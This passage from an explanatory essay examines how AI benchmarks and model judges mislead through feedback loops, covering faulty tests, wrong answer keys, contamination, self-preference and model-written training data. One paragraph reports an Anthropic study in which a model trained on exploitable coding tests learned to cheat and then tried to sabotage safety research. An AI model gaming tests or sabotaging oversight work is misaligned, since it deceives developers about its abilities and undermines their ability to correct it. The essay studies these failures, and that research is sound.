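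Some rejections concerned only style or the project's conventions. In more serious cases, the patch passed every test but broke other code or failed to solve the reported problem.

METR warns against overinterpreting this result. Each model had one attempt and could not respond to the reviewer, as human programmers normally can, and better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better. The maintainers' acceptance rate may have been improving more slowly than the automated score, but the evidence for this depended on which models METR included.

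Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* points out that programmers write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works equally well. METR found few errors of this kind. When maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 problems, they would have accepted a patch for only one of them.

The errors matter more when developers also use tests like these as the reward in training. Suppose a model writes two patches, one sound and one that breaks something no test covers. Both pass and earn the same reward, so training does not favor the sound one. If faulty patches are easier to write, they will become more common. A benchmark with similar tests would then count the change as progress, much as simulated judges approved of answers that training had padded. METR's study does not show that training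 caused the gap it measured, since code can pass its tests and still be poor for many other reasons.

A November 2025 study by Anthropic examined an extreme version of the problem. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on real coding tasks where some of the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to passing a test, for instance by trying to sabotage safety research. Because the researchers taught the model the cheats and deliberately picked tasks that allowed them, the study shows that faulty tests can lead to such misbehavior, but not how often they do in normal training.

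Human review is a better standard than the tests, but it may not stay fixed. METR notes that open-source projects may change what they accept as AI models write and review more of the code. Reviewers' judgement would then also be part of the feedback loop.

### Does a test wear out with use?

Years of testing on the same questions could make benchmark scores meaningless, a problem statisticians have warned about since at least the 1970s. Each time a developer tests a model and keeps a change because the score went up, a little information about the test set leaks into the next model. *BAITBENCH* (2026) lists this as one of three ways a test can reach a model, along with training examples that come from the same source as test examples and training examples that nearly duplicate them.

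The best evidence on repeated testing is surprisingly reassuring. The textbook chapter *Datasets* describes a study in which Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs that researchers had used for years. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could, then tested many published models on the new photographs.

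Every model did worse on the new photographs, by an amount equal to about five years of progress, but the models stayed in nearly the same order. The newest models, whose designers had the most past results to learn from, should have lost the most accuracy if repeated testing had caused the drop. They did not, and on CIFAR-10 the better models lost less. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs differed slightly from the old ones, despite their care.

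Roelofs and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2019 from more than a hundred competitions on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests. Competitors can check their scores on one hidden data set as they work, but their scores on a second hidden set decide the winner. Scores on the two sets were usually close.

This is partly because luck adds little to a test score. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test photographs, so a model that is 90 per cent accurate has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. The luckiest of 1,000 equally good models would score only about one point above its true accuracy. The real gain is probably smaller, because models tend to misclassify the same photographs, which makes their scores rise and fall together.

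Publishing habits may help too. Researchers mostly publish a result only if it clearly beats the previous record, so small lucky gains attract no attention and nobody builds on them. The chapter describes an algorithm called the Ladder that formalizes this habit by announcing a new score only if it beats the best so far by a set margin, and otherwise repeating the old record. This provably keeps the record accurate. The Ladder is one of several ways to limit what developers learn from a test.

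These findings are good evidence that repeated use alone does not ruin a test, but they provide much less evidence about the scoring rule. Recht and colleagues collected new photographs but scored the answers in the same way, and new votes on Arena likewise come from people with the same tastes. If a new set of factual questions still gave no credit for "I don't know", the guessing model would rank first again.

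### Practising for the test

Language models also differ from those image classifiers in that their developers choose the training data as well as the design, and can include material that resembles the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task and do not regard it as malpractice. Training on the test questions themselves is cheating, but a developer who knows that customers will look at MMLU might instead add more multiple-choice questions to the training data.

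Training for a test's format still makes comparisons misleading. Suppose two students know the same amount of history, but one has spent a month on practice papers. That student will do better on this year's examination and on a completely new one in the same format. New questions can reveal that someone memorised the old ones, but not that they practised the format. This kind of training distorts the ranking of models, which held up so well in the photograph study.

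Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that newer models seemed to score higher on MMLU than older models trained with the same amount of computing. To adjust for differences in practice, they gave every model the same extra training on relevant examples before the test. Old and new models then followed the same curve of accuracy against training compute.

The boundary between practice and memorising is blurry. *Soft contamination* studies training examples that have the same meaning as a test question but different wording. It treats them as a source of "shallow generalization", which can raise scores on both the duplicated questions and others of the same type.

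Training a model on a test's task is sensible if people want the model to do exactly that task. Few people use a chatbot mainly to answer multiple-choice questions, however, so a gain that comes from practising the format is worth little to them. Singh and colleagues' ArenaHard experiment falls between these cases, because Arena's questions resemble some of what people ask chatbots but come from a crowd that leans towards software developers. Giving every competing model the same Arena data would show how much of the difference between them came from practice, but this requires permission to train each model further, which companies with closed models may not give.

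## What goes wrong when test questions are kept because models fail them?

Once models answer nearly all of a benchmark's questions correctly, its makers need harder ones. A quick way to find them is to try candidate questions on current models and keep the ones those models get wrong. This creates a feedback loop, because current models' answers determine which questions later models are tested on.

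A model can fail a question because the question is hard or because its answer key is wrong. Suppose a benchmark's makers collect 1,000 candidate questions, 50 of which have a wrong key. Models match the key on 80 per cent of the 950 sound questions and on none of the faulty ones. Keeping only the questions that models fail leaves 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, so the share with wrong keys rises from 5 to 21 per cent.

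In general, if a share e of the keys is wrong and the models answer a share a of the sound questions correctly, the share of wrong keys after filtering is

e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − a))

The better the models get, the worse this becomes:

| Sound questions the models answer correctly | Sound questions kept | Faulty questions kept | Share with a wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% |
| 80% | 190 | 50 | 21% |
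| 95% | 48 | 50 | 51% |
| 99% | 10 | 50 | 84% |

The example slightly overstates the problem, because some wrong keys match common mistakes that models also make, and the filter removes those questions. Expert review can help, but in the second row reviewers would have to catch 40 of the 50 wrong keys just to get back to the original 5 per cent.

### Questions written to fool a model

Researchers were already selecting questions this way before ChatGPT, using a method called adversarial data collection. People write questions while a model answers them, and try to make it fail. Adversarial NLI, a 2020 dataset about whether one statement follows from another, was built this way in three rounds, with a stronger model trained after each round for people to try to fool in the next. Dynabench, a platform that Facebook launched in 2020, offered the same method for several language tasks.

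The approach has had some success. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) recounts that additional rounds of Adversarial NLI improved models' results on adversarial questions. Training on a mixture of adversarial and original data also improved results on the original test. In separate work on offensive language, people found models harder to fool after successive rounds.

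But a test made this way penalises whichever model its makers used as the filter. Kaushik and colleagues had people write questions meant to fool BERT, an early language model, and then tested both BERT and RoBERTa, a close relative. On a random sample of those questions, BERT gave the exact answer 29.6 per cent of the time and RoBERTa 28.6 per cent. On the questions that had fooled BERT, RoBERTa scored 7.3 per cent and BERT scored zero, as it had to. A leaderboard built from those questions would rank BERT below a model that was no better. (Under a scoring rule that gives partial credit for overlapping words, both scored about 17 per cent, so the size of the penalty depends on the scoring.)

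The same effect can make progress look faster than it is. In the example with 1,000 candidates, the models used for filtering score zero on the 240 questions that remain. An equally good new model whose mistakes were unrelated to theirs would answer 152 of the 240 correctly, or 63 per cent. Real models tend to fail the same questions, as RoBERTa's 7.3 per cent suggests, so the false gain is usually much smaller.

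Kaushik and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether adversarial questions make good training data. They randomly assigned crowdworkers to write questions that would fool BERT, questions that would fool another model, ELECTRA, or questions with no model involved. All three groups wrote about the same short Wikipedia passages for the same base pay, and the first two earned a bonus for each question that fooled their assigned model. The researchers then trained models on equal numbers of questions of each type. The table shows how often RoBERTa gave the exact answer after training on three of these sets.

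| Test set | Trained on questions that fooled BERT | Trained on a random sample from the same writers | Trained on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial questions aimed at RoBERTa | 21.9% | 21.3% | 12.8% |
| DROP (also adversarial) | 34.1% | 38.1% | 24.4% |
| NewsQA | 33.8% | 39.5% | 44.0% |
| SQuAD | 60.0% | 65.4% | 66.4% |
| TriviaQA | 37.0% | 43.3% | 47.0% |

Training on adversarial questions improved results on adversarial tests but worsened them on most others. With BERT, training on ordinary questions gave significantly better results than training on adversarial ones on nine of twelve outside test sets, with a gain of more than ten points on six of those.

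The first two columns of results are the most informative because the two training sets had the same writers and incentives, and differed only in that one was limited to questions BERT failed. Training on that set gave worse results on four of the five tests. The experiment used small models and about 11,000 training questions, so it is weak evidence of how much adversarial data would help or harm a current chatbot.

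One cause may be that selection changed the mix of topics. BERT seems to have been good at questions about dates. Among 1,130 ordinary questions, 148 began with "when", compared with 103 in the random sample of questions from people trying to fool BERT and 50 among the questions that did fool it. Even if every answer key is right, a score on a filtered test doesn't measure what share of ordinary questions a model would answer correctly.

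### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known test built by this kind of filtering is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert-written questions. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, created it. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) report that each question was tested on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before it could be submitted. Questions without images were also tested on two other models. A question with an exact answer could be submitted only if every model got it wrong. For a multiple-choice question, at most one model could be right, to allow for a lucky guess.

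The makers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went on to expert reviewers. If every question with a wrong key got through, this step alone multiplied the error rate by about 5.4, turning 3 per cent into 16 per cent. This estimate is rough, since some attempts may have been reworded versions of earlier ones. The reviewers did not have to verify a full solution if doing so would take more than five minutes, which is a light check for questions likely to have an unusually high share of wrong keys.

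In April 2025 the makers removed questions with reported errors and questions whose answers were easy to find online. Scale AI describes using models with web search to help find the easily searchable questions, then checking them manually. A question counted as potentially searchable if a model answered it correctly with web search but not without. Questions with wrong answer keys would also tend to survive this step, because a good search would lead the model to an answer that doesn't match the key.

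Three months later FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI tools for science, published an audit of HLE's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. It used independent experts and an AI agent that searches the scientific literature. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30 per cent of the official answers and supported about 50 per cent, while the remaining 20 per cent depended on interpretation. Ríos attributes the errors to the rule that models had to fail each question. FutureHouse also released a smaller, vetted set of questions (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*).

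One of FutureHouse's examples is a question about the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The official answer was oganesson, an artificial element. Physicists have made only a few atoms of it, and each lasted less than a thousandth of a second. A model that gave the rarest naturally occurring noble gas would have been marked wrong, and its failure would have counted towards keeping the question.

The makers responded with their own reviews. Phan and colleagues report that experts disagreed with 15.4 per cent of the answers in the public set, and with about 18 per cent in biology, chemistry and health. The figure for those three subjects rises to 25 per cent, close to FutureHouse's result, if one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question. Phan and colleagues argue for using several reviewers, because sometimes only one of them knew the old paper that confirmed an answer. They add that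 some questions draw on unpublished laboratory experience, so a literature search won't find support for the answers.

That is a reasonable defence against the 29 per cent figure, but by the makers' own estimate, about one answer in six is still in doubt. To find out how much of the problem the filter caused, someone would also have to audit the questions the makers threw away because models answered them correctly.

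Wrong answer keys matter more as scores rise. When the makers first tested models on the full set, the best score was 8 per cent, by o1, one of the models used for filtering. It scored above zero partly because models don't give the same answer every time. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, which could use tools. Models have clearly improved a great deal, although the filter made the starting point artificially low.

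Suppose that 15.4 per cent of the answer keys are wrong and that Fable 5.2 matched none of them. Its highest possible score would be 84.6 per cent, and wrong keys would account for about 60 per cent of its remaining failures. A new test built from those failures would start with mostly bad questions.

Phan and colleagues had promised HLE-Rolling, a version with continuing corrections and new questions. In 2026 the makers also issued HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, describes HLE-Diamond on its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, as half reasoning and half knowledge, and lists the original HLE as a "legacy" test. In the company's own tests in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68 per cent on HLE-Diamond. This score is not comparable with Fable 5.2's on the original HLE, because the models and questions differ and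 Artificial Analysis does not allow tools on HLE-Diamond.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

In August 2024, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that seemed sound after experienced engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three engineers reviewing each task. The tasks were not chosen because models failed them, but the arithmetic of filtering also applies to those that models still fail after solving most of the others.

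The record score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in the six months to February 2026, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were limiting progress. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they reported.

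They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the 138 tasks. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required details that a correct solution need not have. For example, one task's tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the problem description. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features missing from the description, and the remaining 5.1 per cent had other faults.

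OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 had trouble with, so the 59.4 per cent figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. If all the other tasks are sound, 82 of the 500 are flawed, or 16.4 per cent. A model that solved every sound task and none of the flawed ones would score 83.6 per cent, not far above the record at the time.

The 16.4 per cent is a minimum, because an audit of failures misses tests that are too lenient and faulty tasks that o3 passed by remembering the original solution. METR's review, described in the previous section, suggests that many tests are too lenient, but it found hardly any failed patches that maintainers would have accepted. The two reviews conflict less than they appear to, because a patch can fix the reported problem and still not be good enough for a maintainer to merge.

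OpenAI's other reason for dropping the benchmark was contamination, meaning that models had seen the tasks or their solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called "edit_only", which was not explicitly specified in the task description. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the parameter had appeared in a particular version of Django, the software it was working on.

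To look for more cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task over 15 turns. Each model reproduced the original fix or exact wording from the description for some tasks. GPT-5 had access to the solutions and could have revealed them, so another model checked the strongest cases for leaks. This is convincing evidence that all three models had seen some of the material, but OpenAI did not publish how many tasks this exposure affected or how much it raised any model's score.

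Contamination makes the faulty tests more misleading. If a test requires a function name that isn't in the task description, a good programmer will usually fail it, while a model that has memorized the original code can pass. Differences between scores near the top of the scale may therefore reflect memorization more than programming skill. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of contamination. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

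### When easy questions stop separating models

Benchmark makers still have a good reason to filter. Phan and colleagues point out that leading models already scored above 90 per cent on the multiple-choice test MMLU, which made it hard to tell them apart.

Suppose two models answer the same 950 of a test's 1,000 questions correctly. Of the other 50, one model answers 30 correctly and the other answers 40, so their scores are 98 and 99 per cent. The 950 easy questions cost money to run but don't help show which model is better. If the test's makers replaced them with questions as hard as the other 50, the scores would be about 60 and 80 per cent, with a standard error of about 2 points on the difference. If the answer keys to the hard questions are right, this comparison is clearer than any that easy questions could give, however carefully they were prepared.

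Easy questions can still separate models under a stricter scoring rule. In *Humanity's First Exam*, a Google DeepMind paper, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find simple, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single attempt, but scored 80.5 to 92.4 per cent when they had to succeed consistently across families of four related prompts.

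Model failure also played some part in choosing these prompts, since one criterion was that a leading model's failure should be surprising. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that Google is seeking more through a three-week public contest with $50,000 in prizes for tasks that leading models still fail. Some entries will no doubt have wrong answer keys, but these should be much easier to catch than in HLE because anyone can check the answers, for example by counting the mugs.

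## What goes wrong when models label the data and grade the answers?

Few people can grade a legal argument or a page of scientific writing, so developers often leave that work to a model judge. The same model, or a closely related one, may also have written the tested model's training answers and labelled the comparisons used to train its reward model. If it has the date of a treaty wrong, it will put the wrong date into the training answers, tend to pick answers with that date when it labels comparisons, and mark the date correct in the final test.

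### Rising agreement, flat accuracy

Suppose a judge model gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, according to experts, and grades other models by whether their answers match its own. A second model, the student, also gets 80 right, and its mistakes are unrelated to the judge's. Both are right on 64 questions and both are wrong on 4, so their answers match on 68, and the judge gives the student a score of 68. A developer then trains the student on the judge's answers until it copies all of them. The student's score from the judge rises to 100, but its score from the experts is still 80.

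The table adds a weaker and a stronger student, trained in the same way.

| Student | Experts' score, before and after | Judge's score, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker than the judge | 70 → 80 | 62 → 100 |
| Equal to the judge | 80 → 80 | 68 → 100 |
| Stronger than the judge | 90 → 80 | 74 → 100 |

The judge's scores show a large gain for all three students. The first actually improved by 10 points, not 38, and the third got worse.

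Models share many mistakes even before one of them trains on another's output. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance, and the overlap was greater among more accurate models. Grading with one model's answers instead of the answer key overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader, especially those from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones.

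*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) shows the same thing with search engines. It took the entries to a 2024 search competition, reordered each entry's results with a model-based grader called UMBRELA, and then graded the new order with both UMBRELA and human labels. UMBRELA's grades went up, but the same systems scored only 0.68 to 0.72 out of 1 on the human labels. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) notes that many researchers warn about this circularity but few have measured it.

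### Does a judge favour its own writing?

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarise news articles from two collections and then choose between pairs of summaries. Each model tended to choose its own, a bias called self-preference. For any two of the models, the support each gave its own summaries over the other's added up to more than 100 per cent, which could not happen if both applied the same standard of quality.

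GPT-4 could also pick out its own summaries 73.5 per cent of the time. Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to do this better. Both then scored above 90 per cent, and their self-preference rose as their recognition improved. In another test, the researchers labelled each summary with its writer's name but swapped the names. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 then favoured the summary labelled with their own name on one collection, but the swap made no clear difference on the other. The results suggest that recognition contributes to self-preference, though the researchers don't claim to have proved it.

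Sometimes a judge prefers its own answer because that answer is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) tested this on mathematics, factual questions and code, where the right answer is known. Stronger models chose their own answers more often, and this preference was often justified. Unjustified preference persisted mainly on questions the judge had answered incorrectly.

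A judge that prefers its own wrong answer may not be favouring itself, because a judge that can't solve a problem may prefer any model's wrong answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's own poor answer with another model's poor answer to the same question. On one set of general instructions, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own worse answers a 37.6 per cent chance of being better, compared with 32.7 per cent for other models' worse answers. Only the 4.9-point difference is self-preference. Across 37,448 comparisons, just 10.4 per cent of the self-preference measured by older methods remained after this check.

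The effect reversed on Panickssery and colleagues' summarising task, where GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gave their own worse summaries 18 to 23 points less support than other models' worse summaries. But some models still had a large bias on other tasks, such as 22.9 points for Gemma 2 9B on the general instructions. Roytburg and colleagues also had to rely on other models to determine which answer was worse in tasks without a right answer.

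*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models favour answers from their own family, using 9,312 judgements by four families of open models. No judge saw its own writing. The usual method compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others. This made Qwen look strongly biased (16 points) and Yi unbiased, because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst. Awuni and colleagues instead took the same answers and compared the support they got from a judge in the writer's family with the support they got from the other judges. All four families then showed a bias, from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. The bias didn't change after adjusting for the verdicts of people who didn't know which model had written each answer.

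Judge models probably favour the text of related models because it is more familiar. They assigned each word fragment of a related model's text about twice the probability they assigned to one from an unrelated model, and adjusting for this removed 61 per cent of the effect. Self-preference is real but usually amounts to a few points, which can still change the ranking of closely matched models. The average bias of 6.7 points was larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbours in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard that uses a model judge.

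### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a model it has no obvious connection with, because that model was trained on the judge's text. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this bias in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the small models against one another.

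Let W(i, j) be the share of contests that student i wins when model j is the judge, where student i is the one that learned from model i. For a pair of models i and j, each student contributes

(W(i, i) − A) / A

where A is the average of W(i, i) and W(i, j). The leakage score is the mean of the two students' contributions. If a student wins 60 per cent of contests before its own teacher and 40 per cent before the other judge, A is 50 and the contribution is 20 per cent. The student's real quality affects both win rates, so it mostly cancels out.

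The next table gives scores for students based on Mistral 7B, with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 as the starting pair.

| Who wrote the training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model that had learned from the judge | 19.3–22.3% |
| Another model in the judge's series | 8.9% |
| A model from the same company but a different series | 2.8% |

GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed almost no leakage when paired with each other. This doesn't show that both were fair, because the score compares the two judges and any preference they share cancels out.

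Labelling preferences seems to cause less leakage than writing answers. When GPT-4o and Gemini only picked the better of two answers, and the student models learned from those picks, the leakage score fell to 5.2 per cent.

The judges were no better than chance at identifying their own students' answers, so recognition can't explain the bias here. But a small classifier could tell the three students apart 82.4 per cent of the time, which means their answers still showed their teachers' habits. In a later test, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut one score from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent. *One Bias After Another* warns of a similar weakness in reward models, which can give a chatbot extra reward for a familiar style, whatever the quality of its answers.

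Judges may also share a preference for model-written text in general. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), model judges compared sections of published papers with versions by GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 4.8, and preferred the model's version in 63.5 to 84.6 per cent of cases. Training on those verdicts would encourage more such writing. Scoring rules fitted to expert writing reversed the result. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found that training a model on its own verdicts made its wrong answers more persuasive without making it more accurate.

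### When people copy the model

Human labels should expose these errors, but some now come partly from models. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise research abstracts. The researchers used keystroke records and a detector of model-written text to estimate that 33 to 46 per cent of the workers had used a chatbot. Summarising is easy to hand to a chatbot, so the share may be lower for other tasks.

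Researchers sometimes show annotators a model's suggestions to save time. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara tested this practice with 410 annotators in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025). In the main part of the experiment, people labelled 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about Covid-19 and vaccination, choosing from 20 themes. Five people read each excerpt, and a theme counted if three chose it.

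In a study by Schroeder and colleagues, annotators who worked without suggestions chose, by majority vote, 40 per cent of the labels that GPT-4 had chosen. The figure was 81 to 87 per cent for other annotators who could see GPT-4's labels, and telling them that the labels came from AI made little difference. The researchers graded GPT-4 against both sets of human labels, using a score that combines the share of its labels that were right with the share of the right labels that it found. The same GPT-4 answers scored 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones.

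The content of the labels also changed. Unassisted annotators gave "basing decisions on data" as the reason for vaccination in 4 excerpts, while those who saw suggestions gave it in 19. It's uncertain which is right, because the task is subjective and the suggestions may have helped people notice themes that the unassisted annotators missed. But the labels made with suggestions can't serve as an independent test of GPT-4.

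Expertise doesn't stop annotators from being swayed by a model. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators' agreement with a model rose from 43.9 to 71.5 per cent once they saw its suggestions. More encouragingly, the student annotators in *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) corrected many of the wrong suggestions they got.

### How often do judges agree with people?

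Model judges are cheap, fast and easy to rerun. People also disagree with one another, so a judge's agreement with people should be compared with how well people agree among themselves.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, made this comparison on 14 tasks from political science, such as deciding whether a speech concerns taxes. They labelled the texts themselves and gave 13 models the same instructions. Three other studies from 2026 checked their judges in a similar way. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* graded proposed scientific laws, *EUDAIMONIA* looked for breaches of a rubric in chatbots' answers, and *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* classified what chatbots did when a user disagreed with them. In the table, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

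| Study and task | Judge with people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Nakamura and colleagues, seven clearer tasks | 0.47–0.64 | 0.61 |
| Nakamura and colleagues, seven less clear tasks | 0.29–0.44 | 0.28 |
| *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, validity | 0.82 | 0.82–0.91 |
| *EUDAIMONIA*, breaches of a rubric | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, what happened to the original claim | 0.52 | 0.54 |

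The first two rows leave out the oldest model, which did worse. Nakamura and colleagues also found that models and people had trouble with the same texts. Rewriting one task's vague instructions raised agreement among the three people from 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models improved too.

Model judges do best when the task has definite rules. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 studies in which the judge agreed with experts 66 to 96 per cent of the time, with a median of 83. Agreement was 89 per cent for checking facts in hospital records and 73 per cent for rating mental-health counselling. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o did badly at grading other models' answers to a Polish professional law examination. It gave every model a higher mark than the expert committee did and missed many of the legal weaknesses the committee found. The gap between the highest-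 and lowest-scoring models was 29 points in the committee's marks but only 5 in GPT-4o's.

A judge's agreement with humans also depends on which humans it is compared with. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge's ratings of 1,600 summaries with those of three experts and five crowdworkers. The correlation was 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowdworkers. The crowdworkers agreed well with one another, so they weren't answering at random, but the experts' ratings predicted theirs no better than the judge's did.

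Similar averages can hide different mistakes. In the last row of the table, the judge seems almost as good as a second person. Yet on the cases where both people agreed, it matched them only 44.9 per cent of the time, so it was failing on cases that people found clear. (With two categories instead of four, it matched them 85.2 per cent of the time.)

An agreement rate also doesn't show whether a judge's errors favour one kind of answer. If a judge agreed with experts 83 per cent of the time but its errors all favoured longer answers, it could still teach a model to pad its answers, as reward models with a length bias do.

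### Panels, blind labels and expert samples

If single judges have biases, a panel of different ones might cancel them out. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one statement follows from another, with the majority view of 100 people as the answer key. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is roughly

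k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between their errors. Here φ was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.2 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never bring the total above 1/0.391, or 2.6. The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time and its best member 71.8 per cent. On two other datasets the best member beat the panel, by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

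*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) likewise found no jury that clearly beat the best single judge on any of seven datasets. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reported that panels improved performance by up to 15 per cent, but it measured whether the verdicts were consistent, not whether they were right. Panels are still useful to a developer who has no expert labels and so doesn't know which judge is best, because a panel avoids relying on a single bad one. A panel can also offset each model family's bias towards its own models. This matters because Awuni and colleagues found that the choice of panel changed 18.5 per cent of outcomes.

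Blind labelling, in which people don't see the model's answer first, solves the problem that Schroeder and colleagues measured. It may take little extra time, because their annotators worked no faster with suggestions. Developers also have to stop workers from consulting a chatbot privately, and Nakamura and colleagues disabled copying and pasting for this reason. Hiding the author's name from a model judge helps much less, because preference leakage occurs even when the judge can't identify the author.

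Having experts check a sample is the most promising of the three remedies, provided the sample is random. Checking only the cases where judges disagree takes less work and is good for finding unclear instructions, but it misses errors that all the judges make. In Kohli's main test, all nine judges agreed on 319 questions but were wrong on about 29 of them, which a review of disagreements would have skipped.

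Researchers can also use experts' verdicts to correct a judge's scores. Kim and colleagues recommend doing this separately for each combination of judge and tested model, because the bias depends on both. When Li and colleagues adjusted a judge's scores using a held-out set of examples, its bias towards related students fell from 17.8 to 7.3 points. Giving the judge different instructions or paraphrasing the answers did not help. But Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that if the judge is no more capable than the model it grades, no correction can cut the number of expert labels needed by more than half. A test of a leading model that would take 1,000 expert labels without a judge would still take at least 500 with one.

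## Does training on model-written data make models worse?

Developers collect training data from the web, which contains more and more model-written text, so a model's output can end up in the next model's training data even if nobody asked it to label anything. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) describes an early case at Google, where researchers worried that a translation system would learn from its own online translations and began watermarking them. The harm depends on how faithfully a model reproduces its training data and how much human data continues to be added.

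### Nurses and doctors

Suppose 300 photographs of women in hospital clothes show 200 nurses and 100 doctors, and nothing in the pictures distinguishes the nurses from the doctors. A model that always gives the more likely label will label every new picture "nurse". After it labels 300 more, 500 of the 600 labels are "nurse", and the share of "nurse" labels rises from 67 to 83 per cent. A model that draws labels at random, in the proportions it learned, keeps that share at about 67 per cent.

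The model that always answers "nurse" is right on 67 per cent of new pictures, while the random labeller is right on 56 per cent (⅔ × ⅔ + ⅓ × ⅓). A developer who chose between the two by accuracy would therefore pick the model that distorts the next dataset.

Taori and Hashimoto derive a general limit on this distortion. In each round, people add m labelled examples and the model adds k. The calibration error, δ, is the most by which a label's share in the model's output can differ from its share in the training data. However many rounds pass, the model's output differs from the original human data by at most

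(m + k)/m × δ

A short calculation gives the same figure. If the training data settle at b points above the human level, the model's labels are at b + δ and new human labels are at zero. Averaging the mixture gives b = k(b + δ)/(m + k), so b = kδ/m. The model's output is δ higher, at (m + k)δ/m. Equal numbers of human and model labels double the calibration error, and nine model labels for every human one multiply it by ten. If people stop labelling altogether, the error grows without limit.

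The result assumes that calibration error does not grow with the dataset and that the model does not affect which pictures people take. Taori and Hashimoto tested the result on three tasks.

| Task | Share of new data from the model | Rounds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects, half of them dogs | 50% | 90 | Share labelled "dog" up 0.3 points |
| The same | 80% | 90 | Up 0.8 points |
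| Labelling people in activities that skew female | 50% | 16 | Share labelled female from 90% to 95% |
| The same | 80% | 16 | From 90% to 97% |
| Completing sentences by random sampling | 80% | 13 | Quotation marks per text from 0.4 to 0.6 |
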